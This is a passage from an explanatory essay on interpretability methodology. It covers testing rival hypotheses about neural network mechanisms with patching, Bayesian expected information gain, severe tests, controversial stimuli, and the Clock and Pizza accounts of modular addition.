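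### Necessary and sufficient evidence

Li and colleagues warn that their signatures are necessary but not sufficient conditions for the algorithms. If a model uses the associative algorithm, the prefix needed to restore its answer should double with each layer. If the prefix instead grows by one position per layer, the model is not using that algorithm, provided the auxiliary assumptions hold. But a doubling prefix does not prove that the model uses it.

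For example, a model might gather permutations in blocks of two, four and eight without multiplying them, then multiply them all at the end. Its patching results would look associative, because a₁ would pass through the same positions at the same layers. A linear probe would reveal the difference, because it should not be able to read the states until the model had multiplied the permutations. Another model might calculate every state on the associative schedule but compute its answers another way, like the adding network with a disconnected unit. That model would pass the probing test but fail the patching test. A model that passes both tests is therefore unlikely to be working in either of these ways.

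A second signature adds less evidence when the same wrong mechanism could produce both. If a wrong mechanism had a one in five chance of producing the patching pattern and an independent one in five chance of producing the probing pattern, it would have a one in 25 chance of producing both. The chances are not fully independent here, because both patterns depend on when information from distant positions arrives. A model that combined the same blocks on the same schedule but with a different operation could pass both tests. The attention scores and the errors on long sequences are useful because they depend less on that schedule.

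Another weakness of the parity-associative signature is that the trained models may have given Li and colleagues the idea for the algorithm, in which case the match with those models is partly built in. The algorithm's second step is also vague, so the name can cover several mechanisms. In the models for three objects, the activations near the last layer formed three clusters, each containing one even and one odd order, but which orders shared a cluster varied from run to run. A model for five objects had four clusters, based on the position of one object. Including the algorithm was still better than leaving it out, because with only the other three on the list, a researcher might have described these models as imperfect examples of the associative algorithm.

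### Replications, and two mechanisms missing from the list

The closest replication supports part of the result. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained four Pythia-160M models on three objects, following the earlier recipe but drawing new sequences throughout training. Three looked associative and one learned parity first. Of eight more models with the same architecture, trained from random weights, seven learned parity first, which agrees with the tendency Li and colleagues reported. However, Zhang and Li sorted these models by accuracy alone and did not repeat the patching and probing.

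Zhang and Li did not replicate the associative result for five objects. They ran the original code once, using low-precision arithmetic, and excluded the run because the model never did better than chance. They also trained transformers with 4, 8 and 12 layers, 36 at each depth. Between 28 and 33 at each depth learned parity first, and none looked associative. These models had at most a sixteenth as many parameters as Pythia-160M, so their results do not contradict the original one.

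Most of the small models also stopped after the first stage. In 89 of 108 final evaluations, they had learned the parity but chose at random among the 60 remaining orders. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) describes the same behaviour in four-layer transformers. Those that learned the parity scored 1.5 to 2.0%, close to one in 60, and the others scored 0.7 to 1.0%, close to one in 120.

If the model uses an algorithm outside the four, "find the parity, then guess", shuffling the permutations should leave its output unchanged, because parity does not depend on their order. Zhang and Li tested this on similar tasks, including permutations of four objects. The models tracked the first few positions exactly, but beyond those, reordering the earlier inputs made very little difference.

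This rival creates a problem for classifying models by their accuracy after 10,000 steps, as Li and colleagues did in their steering experiments. A model that has learned only parity also predicts parity correctly on longer sequences than it predicts states, so it could be classified as parity-associative even if it never combines blocks. The problem does not affect the models that Li and colleagues patched and probed after training.

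Zhang and Li found another mechanism when they restricted the inputs. When the only moves were a quarter-turn and a reflection, their three-layer networks tracked a square through sequences of 100 moves with over 99.9% accuracy. Combining blocks in pairs for three layers would cover only eight moves, so the networks have too few layers for the associative algorithm to be a plausible explanation. They could instead use a shortcut, because the square's final position depends only on whether three counts are even or odd: the number of quarter-turns, the number of reflections, and the number of quarter-turns at even-numbered positions.

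Zhang and Li used patching to compare counting with a model that stores running products. They ran the network on an input with one odd-position move and one even-position move changed, then copied only the odd-position activations into the original run. If the network counts, the answer should change as if only the odd-position move had been different. If each position holds the product so far, the answer should depend on which changed move came later, and sometimes reflect both. The answers shifted as counting predicts. Zhang and Li then fixed 18 criteria in advance and tested two new networks. One met all 18 and the other met 14. Counting takes a fixed number of layers, so it is close to the parallel algorithm that Li and colleagues did not find. It may have appeared here because the moves were restricted.

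It is also unclear whether language models use any of these algorithms on ordinary text, which Li and colleagues left open. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied larger pretrained models on passages about objects in boxes, such as "Remove the jar from Box 2." They also wrote down what each hypothesis predicts. If a model updates the contents of all the boxes as it reads, a probe at the end of the passage should find where every object is. In CodeLlama-13B, these probes were less than 30% accurate for the objects mentioned (chance was about 12%). Probes for whether an object was in the box the question asked about were nearly 90% accurate (chance was 50%).

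The model might still have applied the changes to that box one after another once it reached the question. In that case, probes for the box's earlier contents should do best in earlier layers, and probes for its final contents in later ones. Tang and colleagues found no such order and concluded that the model gathers the relevant information in parallel. They suspect their result differs from Li and colleagues' because the passages name each object that moves, which lets the model look up the relevant sentences without working out every intermediate state.

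## Choosing the experiment that separates the rivals

Once each rival has its own signature, a researcher may have dozens of possible experiments. The researcher can use probability theory to estimate how useful each one would be before running it.

Consider an invented example. A language model completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One attention head seems to help, and a researcher has three explanations of what it does:

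- Identity: it copies the name that appears only once, wherever that name stands.
- Position: it copies whichever name comes first.
- All names: it raises the logits of names in general, and other parts of the model choose between them.

The researcher has no reason to prefer any of these, so each starts with a probability of one third.

One possible experiment is to ablate the head and see whether accuracy falls. The head is useful under all three explanations, so suppose the probability of a fall is 0.9 under each.

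Another experiment is to swap the names' positions, as researchers also do when they study how models link an object to its owner. The sentence becomes "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and the right answer is still "Mary". The researcher measures how much the head adds to each name's logit. The head should favour Mary under the identity explanation, John under the position explanation, and neither under the all-names explanation. Measurements are noisy and the head may behave oddly in some sentences, so suppose that under each explanation the predicted outcome has a probability of 0.8 and each of the other two has a probability of 0.1.

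### Likelihoods and Bayes' rule

The probability that a hypothesis H gives to a result is its likelihood. Bayes' rule combines the likelihood with the probability H had beforehand:

P(H | result) = P(H) × P(result | H) / P(result).

P(result) is the sum of P(H) × P(result | H) over all the hypotheses. If the ablation reduces accuracy, the new probability of the identity explanation is (⅓ × 0.9) / 0.9, which is still one third. The researcher has learned nothing about which explanation is right, even though all three predicted the result with confidence. If the swap favours Mary, the identity explanation rises to

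(⅓ × 0.8) / (⅓ × 0.8 + ⅓ × 0.1 + ⅓ × 0.1) = 0.8,

and the other two fall to 0.1 each.

For two hypotheses, the rule is simpler in terms of odds. The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is one likelihood divided by the other. The ratio between identity and position is 8 for the swap and 1 for the ablation.

A high likelihood ratio does not by itself make a hypothesis probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives the example of an HIV test that is positive for 99% of people with the virus and 5% of people without it, a ratio of 19.8. If only 1% of the people who take the test have the virus, a positive result raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 1 to 5, so the person probably does not have it. Similarly, a mechanism that was implausible to begin with may still be implausible after passing a good test.

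Platt's exclusion is the case in which the observed result has a likelihood of zero under a hypothesis, so Bayes' rule reduces the hypothesis's probability to zero. In practice the likelihood is rarely exactly zero, because an auxiliary assumption may have failed.

### Expected information gain

The researcher does not know in advance how an experiment will turn out, but can calculate how much it should reduce uncertainty on average. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

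H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The expected information gain of an experiment is the entropy of its outcome minus the average entropy of the outcome given each hypothesis:

gain = H(Y) − Σ P(H) × H(Y | H).

The first term is large when the researcher cannot predict the result. Subtracting the second removes the unpredictability that would remain even if the researcher knew which hypothesis was true. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) credits the idea to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who published it in 1956.

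For the ablation, both terms are 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0. For the swap, the three outcomes are equally likely beforehand, which gives an entropy of 1.58 bits. Given any one explanation, their probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.92 bits, so the gain is about 0.66 bits. Without noise, the second term would be zero, and a single swap would provide all 1.58 bits needed to identify the right explanation.

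The formula also shows why testing one favourite at a time is inefficient. Suppose there are eight equally probable rivals and the experiments are noise-free. An experiment that splits the rivals into two groups of four gains 1 bit, and three experiments of this kind identify the right one. An experiment that separates one rival from the other seven gains only 0.54 bits, and the researcher may need seven such experiments.

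*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) describes how to repeat the calculation after each result, starting from the new probabilities. This is close to Platt's cycle, except that weakened hypotheses stay on the list. After one swap that favours Mary, a second swap would be worth 0.34 bits. If it gave the same result, the probability of the identity explanation would rise to 0.97, provided the errors in the two experiments were independent. If the first result was due to something peculiar about the name Mary, a swap in another sentence about Mary would probably give the same result.

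The expected gain also depends on the starting probabilities. *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (2022) illustrates this with two medical tests whose expected gains depend on how common the condition is. In the example of the head, a researcher who was already 90% sure of the identity explanation would expect only 0.19 bits from the swap. Someone with what Chamberlin called "parental affection" for a hypothesis could therefore calculate, correctly from those numbers, that testing it was hardly worth doing.

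The kind of information an experiment provides also matters. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) chooses scientific experiments by expected information gain, which it divides into information about which family of models is right and information about the parameter values within each family. An experiment that precisely measured how strongly the head promotes names could score well on the second part but do little to separate the three explanations.

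### Severe tests

In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that a claim has passed a severe test only if the test would probably have found flaws in the claim if there were any. The ablation is not a severe test of the identity explanation, because there is a 90% chance of the same result if one of the other two explanations is true. For the swap, that chance is only 10%.

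In Mayo's view, a claim can be probable but badly tested. Someone who is 95% sure of the identity explanation before ablating the head will still be 95% sure afterwards, but will not have tested it against the other two.

Severity also depends on how the researcher found the result. Suppose a researcher tries the swap on 20 heads, none of which copies by identity, and reports only those that seem to copy this way. The likelihood ratio for a single head is still 8, but if each test has a 10% chance of a misleading result, the search has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, chance of producing at least one. *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025) warns about this kind of selection. A Bayesian can also allow for it by calculating the probability of the whole report instead of the single result.

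In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) recommend severe tests for interpretability, in which researchers ask how likely a method is to reveal that a mechanism is absent. Their example is the hypothesis that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts by acting as a memory. One set of weights responds to a subject such as France, and a matching set promotes associated words such as "Paris". The hypothesis predicts which weights should respond to the subject and which words the matching weights should promote. Vilas and colleagues advise checking that neither an untrained network nor any other plausible mechanism would match these predictions.

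They also suggest studying failures. A model may fail to state a fact because it never learned it or because the prompt was badly worded. Presumably different things go wrong inside the model in these cases, so a good account of recall should distinguish them.

Researchers can measure how often a method fails to detect that a mechanism is absent by trying it on systems whose design they know. Wu and colleagues did something similar with a network for addition modulo 53, which could not use cosets. The interventions that had seemed to support the coset explanation gave much the same results in this network, so they had not tested the explanation severely.

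### Searching for inputs on which rivals disagree

Swapping two names was an easy test to think of. When the rivals are complicated, a computer can search for inputs that separate them. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) did this in *Controversial stimuli* to compare neural networks as models of human vision. Many networks recognise ordinary pictures almost perfectly, so those pictures do little to show which network sees as people do. The researchers instead created controversial stimuli, images that two networks classify differently. Because the two networks disagree, at least one must also disagree with a person who classifies the image.

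To create an image that network A reads as a 7 and network B reads as a 3, they started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to increase this score:

min{P_A(7), 1 − P_A(3), P_B(3), 1 − P_B(7)}.

P_A(7) is the probability, according to network A, that the image contains a 7. The score is the smallest of the four numbers, so it is high only if both networks are confident and they disagree. The researchers kept images that scored at least 0.75.

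In the first experiment, the researchers compared nine networks that recognise handwritten digits. Thirty people saw 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones, and rated how likely each image was to contain each digit. The network whose answers correlated best with people's ratings had learned what images of each digit look like, not only how to label them. It also used a separate network for each digit, which might have explained its success. To test this, the researchers gave an ordinary classifier the same structure, and its answers became no more like people's.

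The second experiment used 60 participants to compare seven networks that recognise objects such as cats and horses. A network trained both to label images and to model what they look like did best.

None of the 16 networks predicted people's answers as well as other people's answers did, even after allowing for differences between individuals. The winners were also worse than some ordinary classifiers on the natural images. So even the best network was not a correct model of human vision. When two ordinary classifiers disagreed about an image, people often saw no digit, which was evidence against both classifiers.

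In interpretability, the rivals are explanations of how a neural network works. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model that translates English into Spanish and has a neuron that makes it choose the masculine "el". If every doctor in the training data is male and every male is a doctor, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male". Sentences like those in the training data can't settle the question, but one about a female doctor or a male nurse could, because the two readings predict different activity there. If the neuron represents "doctor", the model may be choosing a gender based on profession, whereas a neuron that represents "male" is not evidence of such a bias.

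The 2025 paper *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* trained 270 models to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules classified every training string correctly. One checks that there are as many opening as closing parentheses, and the other checks that they are properly nested. The string "())(" separates the rules, because the counts match but the nesting is wrong. The researchers used such strings to find out which rule each model had learned, then examined whether its internal activity on ordinary strings could have predicted this. In a related task of turning statements into questions, a hierarchical pattern of attention did predict which models would follow a hierarchical rule on new inputs.

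A researcher with only one explanation can search for inputs where its predictions differ from the network's output. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) does this for proposed circuits. In one example, the input is a Python function whose arguments include "context", "user" and "tag", followed by documentation that already describes "context" and "user". The full model correctly continues with "tag", but the circuit favours "result", an earlier argument. Such an input shows that the circuit is incomplete, but not what is missing.

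### Agents that compare hypotheses

Some interpretability agents (AI systems that plan and run their own experiments) now consider several hypotheses at once. The instructions in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) tell an agent to think of two to five hypotheses after each result and design experiments to find the most likely one. By contrast, the validation instructions in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) ask what should happen if the current hypothesis is correct, but not what should happen if a rival hypothesis is correct.

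*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that proposes and revises competing explanations of sparse autoencoder features in Google's Gemma 2 models. For each explanation, the system writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and scores the explanation on seven measures. A revised explanation beat the original label for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

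These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the original label competed with up to four revisions. With four revisions, if all five labels were equally good, one of the revisions would come first 80% of the time by chance.

An individual case is more convincing. The original label for one feature described expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting, but the feature activated mainly on informal French. All four revised labels included informal French but kept the reference to technology. Testing the feature on informal French about cooking and on English text about a broken router would help show whether the label needs both parts. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that such controls must keep fixed whatever is essential to the explanation. For example, a feature for a point of grammar should still activate when the words change, but a feature for a particular word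 need not.

For another feature, explanations involving computer code and medical research scored similarly, and the system reported several possibilities instead of choosing one.

### Where the calculation can mislead

The likelihoods for the invented head were guesses. If the outcome each explanation predicts had a probability of only 0.5 under that explanation, and the other two outcomes 0.25 each, the expected gain from the swap would fall from 0.66 bits to 0.085, and the favoured explanation would reach a probability of only 0.5. The swap would still be more informative than the ablation, so rough likelihoods can be good enough for choosing between experiments but not for stating a final probability. Researchers could improve the estimates by building small networks that copy names in each of the three ways and counting how often the swap identifies the right one, though a larger model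 might be less predictable.

Golan and colleagues considered expected information gain the ideal way to choose their images, but they used the simpler disagreement score because calculating the gain for complex networks would have required strong assumptions.

A hypothesis missing from the list can cause a larger error. If the head promotes women's names, the swap would favour Mary, and the calculation would give the false identity explanation a probability of 0.8. If the researcher had started with all four explanations at equal probabilities, and this result was as likely under the fourth as under identity, those two would each have ended at 0.44. The researcher could then separate them with a sentence in which Mary gives John the drink.

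Missing hypotheses also affect which experiments the calculation recommends. Rainforth and colleagues give the example of someone who assumes a straight-line relationship between two quantities. Under that assumption, the most informative measurements are always at the two ends of the range, so the person never measures the middle, where a curve would show up. Adding "none of these" to the list does not help, because the formula requires definite predictions and "none of these" makes none. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (Catanach and Das, 2023) proposes a separate measure of how well an experiment can detect that the assumed model is wrong, and demonstrates it on models of a spring and an F-16 aircraft.

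Finally, experiments differ in the resources they require, and Ginebra (2007) notes in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* that the usual formulation leaves this out. Before swapping the names, the researcher could check how much the head adds to each name's logit in the original sentence. The head should favour Mary under the identity and position explanations, but neither name under the all-names explanation. If this check is right 90% of the time, its expected information gain is 0.48 bits. That is less than the swap provides, but the check might take ten minutes with saved activations, while writing and checking a good set of swapped sentences might take a day. The check is a sensible place to start, but repeating it would never separate identity from position. Rainforth and colleagues warn more generally against always choosing the experiment with the largest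 immediate gain, because each choice also affects how much the researcher can learn from later experiments.

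## Rivals that are both true, or turn out to be one mechanism

The calculations for the invented attention head assumed that exactly one of the three explanations was true. If the head copied names partly by identity and partly by position, Bayes' rule would still have divided all the probability among three incomplete explanations. In real language models, three explanations of how they recall which person loves which thing all turned out to be partly right. Researchers still disagree about whether two explanations of how networks do modular addition describe different mechanisms.

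### Three ways to recall who loves what

To answer questions about "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", a language model has to keep track of which food goes with which person. Several studies had concluded that models do this by position. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that position is only one of three mechanisms. If the question is "What does Tim love?", they work like this:

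- The positional mechanism finds that Tim is in the fourth pair, then fetches the food in the fourth pair.
- The lexical mechanism fetches the food that goes with the name "Tim".
- The reflexive mechanism fetches "tea" by following a pointer to that word.

The reflexive mechanism makes more sense for the reverse question, "Who loves tea?", than for the original, where it seems circular because the model must already have found "tea" to have a pointer to it. Since "Tim" comes before "tea", the activations at "tea" can contain "Tim", but those at "Tim" cannot contain "tea". The model therefore cannot answer the reverse question by looking for a name marked "tea". It must first identify the right name and produce a pointer to it, which a later step follows to retrieve the name.

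All three mechanisms answer "tea" when the question is about Tim, so the researchers needed activation patching to tell them apart. They wrote a second text: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" The answer here is "pie", from the second pair. They ran the model on this text and copied its last-token activations, at the layer just before the model retrieves its answer, into the run on the first text.

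| Mechanism | What the patch carries over | Answer from the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "The second pair" | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None (the patch has no effect) | Nothing | tea |

This is close to Platt's ideal of a crucial experiment, but no single mechanism explained all the answers. In their main experiments, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used 20 groups of three items each. In Gemma 2 2B, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone when it pointed to the first or last group, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle of the list. The reflexive mechanism mattered most when the question asked for the first item in a group, and the lexical mechanism mattered most when the question asked for the last. Both contributed when the question asked for the second.

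Many other answers matched none of the three predictions, but they clustered around the group that the positional mechanism predicted. The model seemed to encode the position only roughly, and often picked a neighbouring group.

Most of the earlier evidence for position came from texts with two or three pairs. The positional mechanism works best on the first and last pairs, and these texts have at most one pair in between. They also have too few pairs to separate all three mechanisms with a single patch, which takes at least four because the three predictions and the unpatched answer must all be different words. Two earlier studies had used seven groups and found that position predicted the model's answers poorly. In hindsight, that was a sign that the list of hypotheses was incomplete.

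The reflexive mechanism predicted "pie", but "pie" was also the model's answer to the second text, so the patch might have carried over a finished answer. To check this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text to say that Ann loves cod, a word that does not appear in the first text. If the patch carried over a finished answer, the model should still say "cod", but a pointer to "cod" would have nothing to point to in the first text. The model did not say "cod".

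To test whether the model just avoids answers that are missing from the text, the researchers repeated the patch one layer later, after the model had retrieved its answer. This time it said "cod", so nothing after that layer was blocking the word. The test could have missed a check within that one layer, but such a check would be hard to tell apart from a failure to follow a pointer.

### How much each mechanism contributes

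Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote a formula for how the mechanisms combine. Suppose that, after a patch, the positional mechanism points to group P, the lexical mechanism to group L, and the reflexive mechanism to group R. The score for answering with the item in group i is

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; P, σ²) + w_lex(L) · [i = L] + w_ref(R) · [i = R].

N is a bell curve that peaks at P, and its width σ can vary with P. The expression [i = L] is 1 if i is L and 0 otherwise. The three w's are weights, and the lexical and reflexive weights can differ from group to group. In the example with four pairs, P is 2, L is 1 and R is 3. "Jam" gets the curve's peak value, "ale" and "pie" each get a smaller value from the curve plus an added weight, and "tea" gets only a small value from the curve's tail. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

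With 20 groups, there are 8,000 combinations of P, L and R. The researchers ran 150 patches for each combination and averaged the model's answer probabilities. They fitted the formula to 70% of the combinations and tested it on some of the rest. The table shows how closely each account matched the model, averaged over questions about the first, second and third items. A score of 1 means identical probabilities.

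| Account | Similarity |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms, with blurred position | 0.95 |
| All three mechanisms, with exact position | 0.85 |
| Blurred position only | 0.76 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.50 |
| Exact position only (the earlier view) | 0.44 |

The earlier view did worse than a uniform guess because it put all the probability on one group, often the wrong one. But the gap between the mixture's 0.95 and exact position's 0.44 makes the positional account look worse than it is, because the mixture has 44 adjustable parameters and exact position has none. Blurred position has four, which raise the score to 0.76. A believer in the positional mechanism could therefore have kept it by admitting that it is imprecise, though adding the other two mechanisms would still have improved the fit.

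When causes combine, removing one mechanism at a time can still exclude hypotheses. For questions about the first item in a group, removing the lexical term lowered the score only from 0.95 to 0.94, but removing the reflexive term lowered it to 0.69. The second result counts heavily against the hypothesis that the model uses only position and the lexical mechanism. For questions about the last item, the same hypothesis scored 0.92, close to the full mixture's 0.94. As Chamberlin expected of the Great Lakes, the useful question was how much each cause contributed, and here that depended on which item the model was asked about.

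The three mechanisms appeared in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers tested most of these models on only two tasks, and ran all ten tasks only on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. The similarity scores in the table come from Gemma 2 2B on one music task, though the researchers report similar trends for Qwen2.5 7B and for other tasks.

The balance also shifted when the researchers put filler sentences between the groups, up to 10,000 tokens in all. The lexical mechanism weakened. The positional mechanism gained some influence but became more blurred, especially in the first half of the text. The researchers suggest this may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long documents.

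### Different algorithms for different inputs

The formula describes averages over many runs, so it does not show whether the mechanisms combine in every run or whether different texts trigger different ones. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) offer a way to state the second kind of hypothesis in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers x, y and z, each from 1 to 10, and used interchange interventions to test what each layer holds.

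Up to layer 4, the results fitted the hypothesis that the network holds x, y and z separately. By layer 11, they fitted only the hypothesis that it holds the total. Between those layers, no hypothesis about a partial sum explained all the results. The hypothesis that the network has already computed x + y fitted better than those for y + z or x + z, probably because x and y come first in the input.

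Such partial success is hard to interpret, because a hypothesis that correctly predicts 70% of the patched answers might be right about some inputs or a misleading description of all of them. Pîslar and colleagues propose combined causal models, which assign different inputs to different algorithms. In their example, a network adds x and y first if x is at most 3, adds y and z first if x is between 4 and 6, and adds all three numbers at once if x is larger.

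One of the algorithms that Pîslar and colleagues list always passes. It holds the total and outputs it, with no steps in between, so a big enough patch matches its prediction at every layer. Assigning all inputs to it would give a perfect faithfulness score without explaining anything. Pîslar and colleagues therefore also measure strength, the share of inputs assigned to some other algorithm. A researcher can usually raise one score by lowering the other.

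They also tested the method on a logic task with 64 possible inputs. In one comparison, no single algorithm could explain more than half the inputs with perfect faithfulness, while a combination explained 75%. The combination could not have done worse than the best single algorithm, because the procedure starts with the algorithm that covers the most inputs and then adds others. It also chooses the inputs by checking which patches succeeded. Because the result is a list of inputs rather than a rule such as "x is at most 3", it does not predict which algorithm the network will use for an unlisted input. The formula for the three recall mechanisms is better in this respect, because it ties their contributions to position, and it predicted held-out combinations.

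### The Clock and the Pizza

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 is 1 modulo 12. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues concluded that a small transformer trained on such sums turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. The transformer represents a number a as the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, where w = 2πk/n, n is the modulus, and k is a whole number called the frequency. If n is 12 and k is 1, w is 30° and the points are spaced like the hours on a clock.

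In this Clock algorithm, the network multiplies the coordinates of the points for a and b to get the point at angle w(a + b). For example,

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

It then compares this point with the point for each candidate answer c:

Clock logit(c) = cos(w(a + b − c)).

The logit reaches its highest value, 1, when c is the right answer.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found evidence for a different algorithm in similar networks. The Pizza algorithm takes the average of the two points, which lies halfway between them and usually inside the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 is in the direction of 3, and the midpoint of 8 and 10 is in the direction of 9. Both pairs add up to 6 modulo 12, and both midpoints are on the same line through the centre. The network can therefore read the sum from the line. It does this by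 doubling the midpoint's angle, so 3 o'clock (90°) and 9 o'clock (270°) both become 6 o'clock. Doubling an angle in this way requires absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily produce, but does not require multiplying the two inputs. The result is

Pizza logit(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle. It makes the signal weaker when the two numbers are far apart, as these four sums show:

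| Sum (modulo 12) | Clock logit for 6 | Pizza logit for 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 + 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 + 4 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 1 + 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 + 6 | 1 | 0 |

For 0 + 6, the two points are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre. All 12 Pizza logits are zero, so they don't distinguish between the possible answers. The Clock logits are still highest for the correct answer, 6, and fall to 0.87 for 5 and 7, and to −1 for 0. No later step could recover the answer from the midpoint alone, because 1 + 7 has the same midpoint and a different answer.

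You could therefore identify the algorithm of a network with one frequency from its answer to 0 + 6. The difference is harder to see in trained networks because they use several frequencies, and numbers on opposite sides of one circle are closer together on another. Zhong and colleagues also used the modulus 59, which is odd, so no two numbers are exactly opposite. A Pizza network had 100% accuracy with six circles, but only 32.8% when they kept just one.

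"The Clock and the Pizza" proposed two measures for telling the Clock and Pizza algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the representations of a and b. The responses should be the same for Pizza, which uses only the average of the two representations. Distance irrelevance measures how much the right answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, as a fraction of how much it varies overall. It should be low for Pizza, whose signal depends on that difference.

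| Measure | Network with fixed attention | Network with ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The network with fixed attention gives every token the same weight, so attention cannot help multiply the inputs. After the researchers isolated single circles in this network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%. They concluded that this network uses Pizza and the other network uses Clock.

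The evidence against Clock in the first network is stronger than the evidence for Clock in the second. Under the Clock formula, the correct answer's logit is constant, so distance irrelevance should have no variation to measure. The second network's value of 0.85 therefore describes variation that the formula does not predict. It shows that the network is not behaving as Pizza should, but a third algorithm could also produce that value.

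Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention set at different levels between fixed and ordinary. As attention increased, the measures switched from values typical of Pizza to those typical of Clock, and wider networks switched at higher levels of attention. Some networks near the boundary may use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others. Neither algorithm is meant to cover every network. Only 34% of their successful one-layer networks arranged the numbers in near-perfect circles, and they left the others for later study.

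### A Pizza network with Clock outputs

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found that one network can look like Pizza in the middle and like Clock at the end. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, they trained 151 networks with fixed attention. In the one they studied most closely, the Clock formula fitted the final logits better than the Pizza formula did, with R² values (the share of variation a formula explains) of 0.98 and 0.86. They then split each neuron's output into the two parts that Wu and colleagues had used, s/2 and |s|/2. The Pizza formula fitted the contribution from the absolute value better, with an R² of 0.99 compared with 0.85 for Clock.

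They traced the difference to a second, weaker signal. Most neurons respond mainly to one frequency but also slightly to twice that frequency, and the second response adds a term proportional to

−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)).

This term helps most where Pizza is weakest. For 0 + 6 modulo 12, the first factor is −cos(180°), which is 1, so the term peaks at the right answer. For 3 + 3 it is −1, so the term reduces a signal that is already strong. With a weight of 0.4, for example, the term changes the logits for 6 in the four sums above from 1, 0.87, 0.50 and 0 to 0.60, 0.67, 0.70 and 0.40. The new logits are much more even, as the Clock formula requires.

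Zhong and colleagues had noticed the same term, which they called an "accompanying pizza", but thought it contributed little to the final predictions. Isolating one circle at a time would have removed the term, which helps explain why the Pizza formula fitted their isolated logits so well. Someone looking only at outputs could have concluded that Yip and colleagues' network used the Clock algorithm, although its attention could not multiply the inputs.

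### One abstract algorithm, or one mechanism?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem breaks a large modular sum into several smaller ones. For example, 0 + 6 modulo 12 can be found from its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. The remainder after division by 3 is 0, so the answer must be 0, 3, 6 or 9. The remainder after division by 4 is 2, and 6 is the only one of those four numbers that fits.

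Each of these lists is a coset, like the sets of permutations in the networks trained on S₅. But 59 is prime, so addition modulo 59 has no useful cosets. McCracken and colleagues propose that the networks use approximate cosets instead. Each frequency puts the 59 numbers around a circle in a different order, and a neuron with that frequency is active for the numbers on one arc. At any one frequency, some wrong answers are close to the right one. At another frequency those answers are usually far away, so only the right answer does well at all of them. In a simplified version, the network's logit is

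logit(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n),

where the sum runs over the frequencies k.

They also proved that a few frequencies are enough. With a modulus of 59, their theorem implies that four randomly chosen frequencies have at least an even chance of putting the right answer ahead of every wrong one by more than 0.4. With a modulus of 59², or 3,481, seven frequencies have at least an even chance of giving a lead of more than 0.7. The number of frequencies that networks learned also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

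Other evidence came from networks with one to four layers, where single-frequency waves described nearly all the first-layer neurons well. Across a wide range of training settings, the researchers could replace neurons with fitted waves without reducing accuracy. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, networks were more likely to learn frequencies that produce exact cosets. This result favours the remainder account, because neither the Clock nor the Pizza formula obviously explains this tendency.

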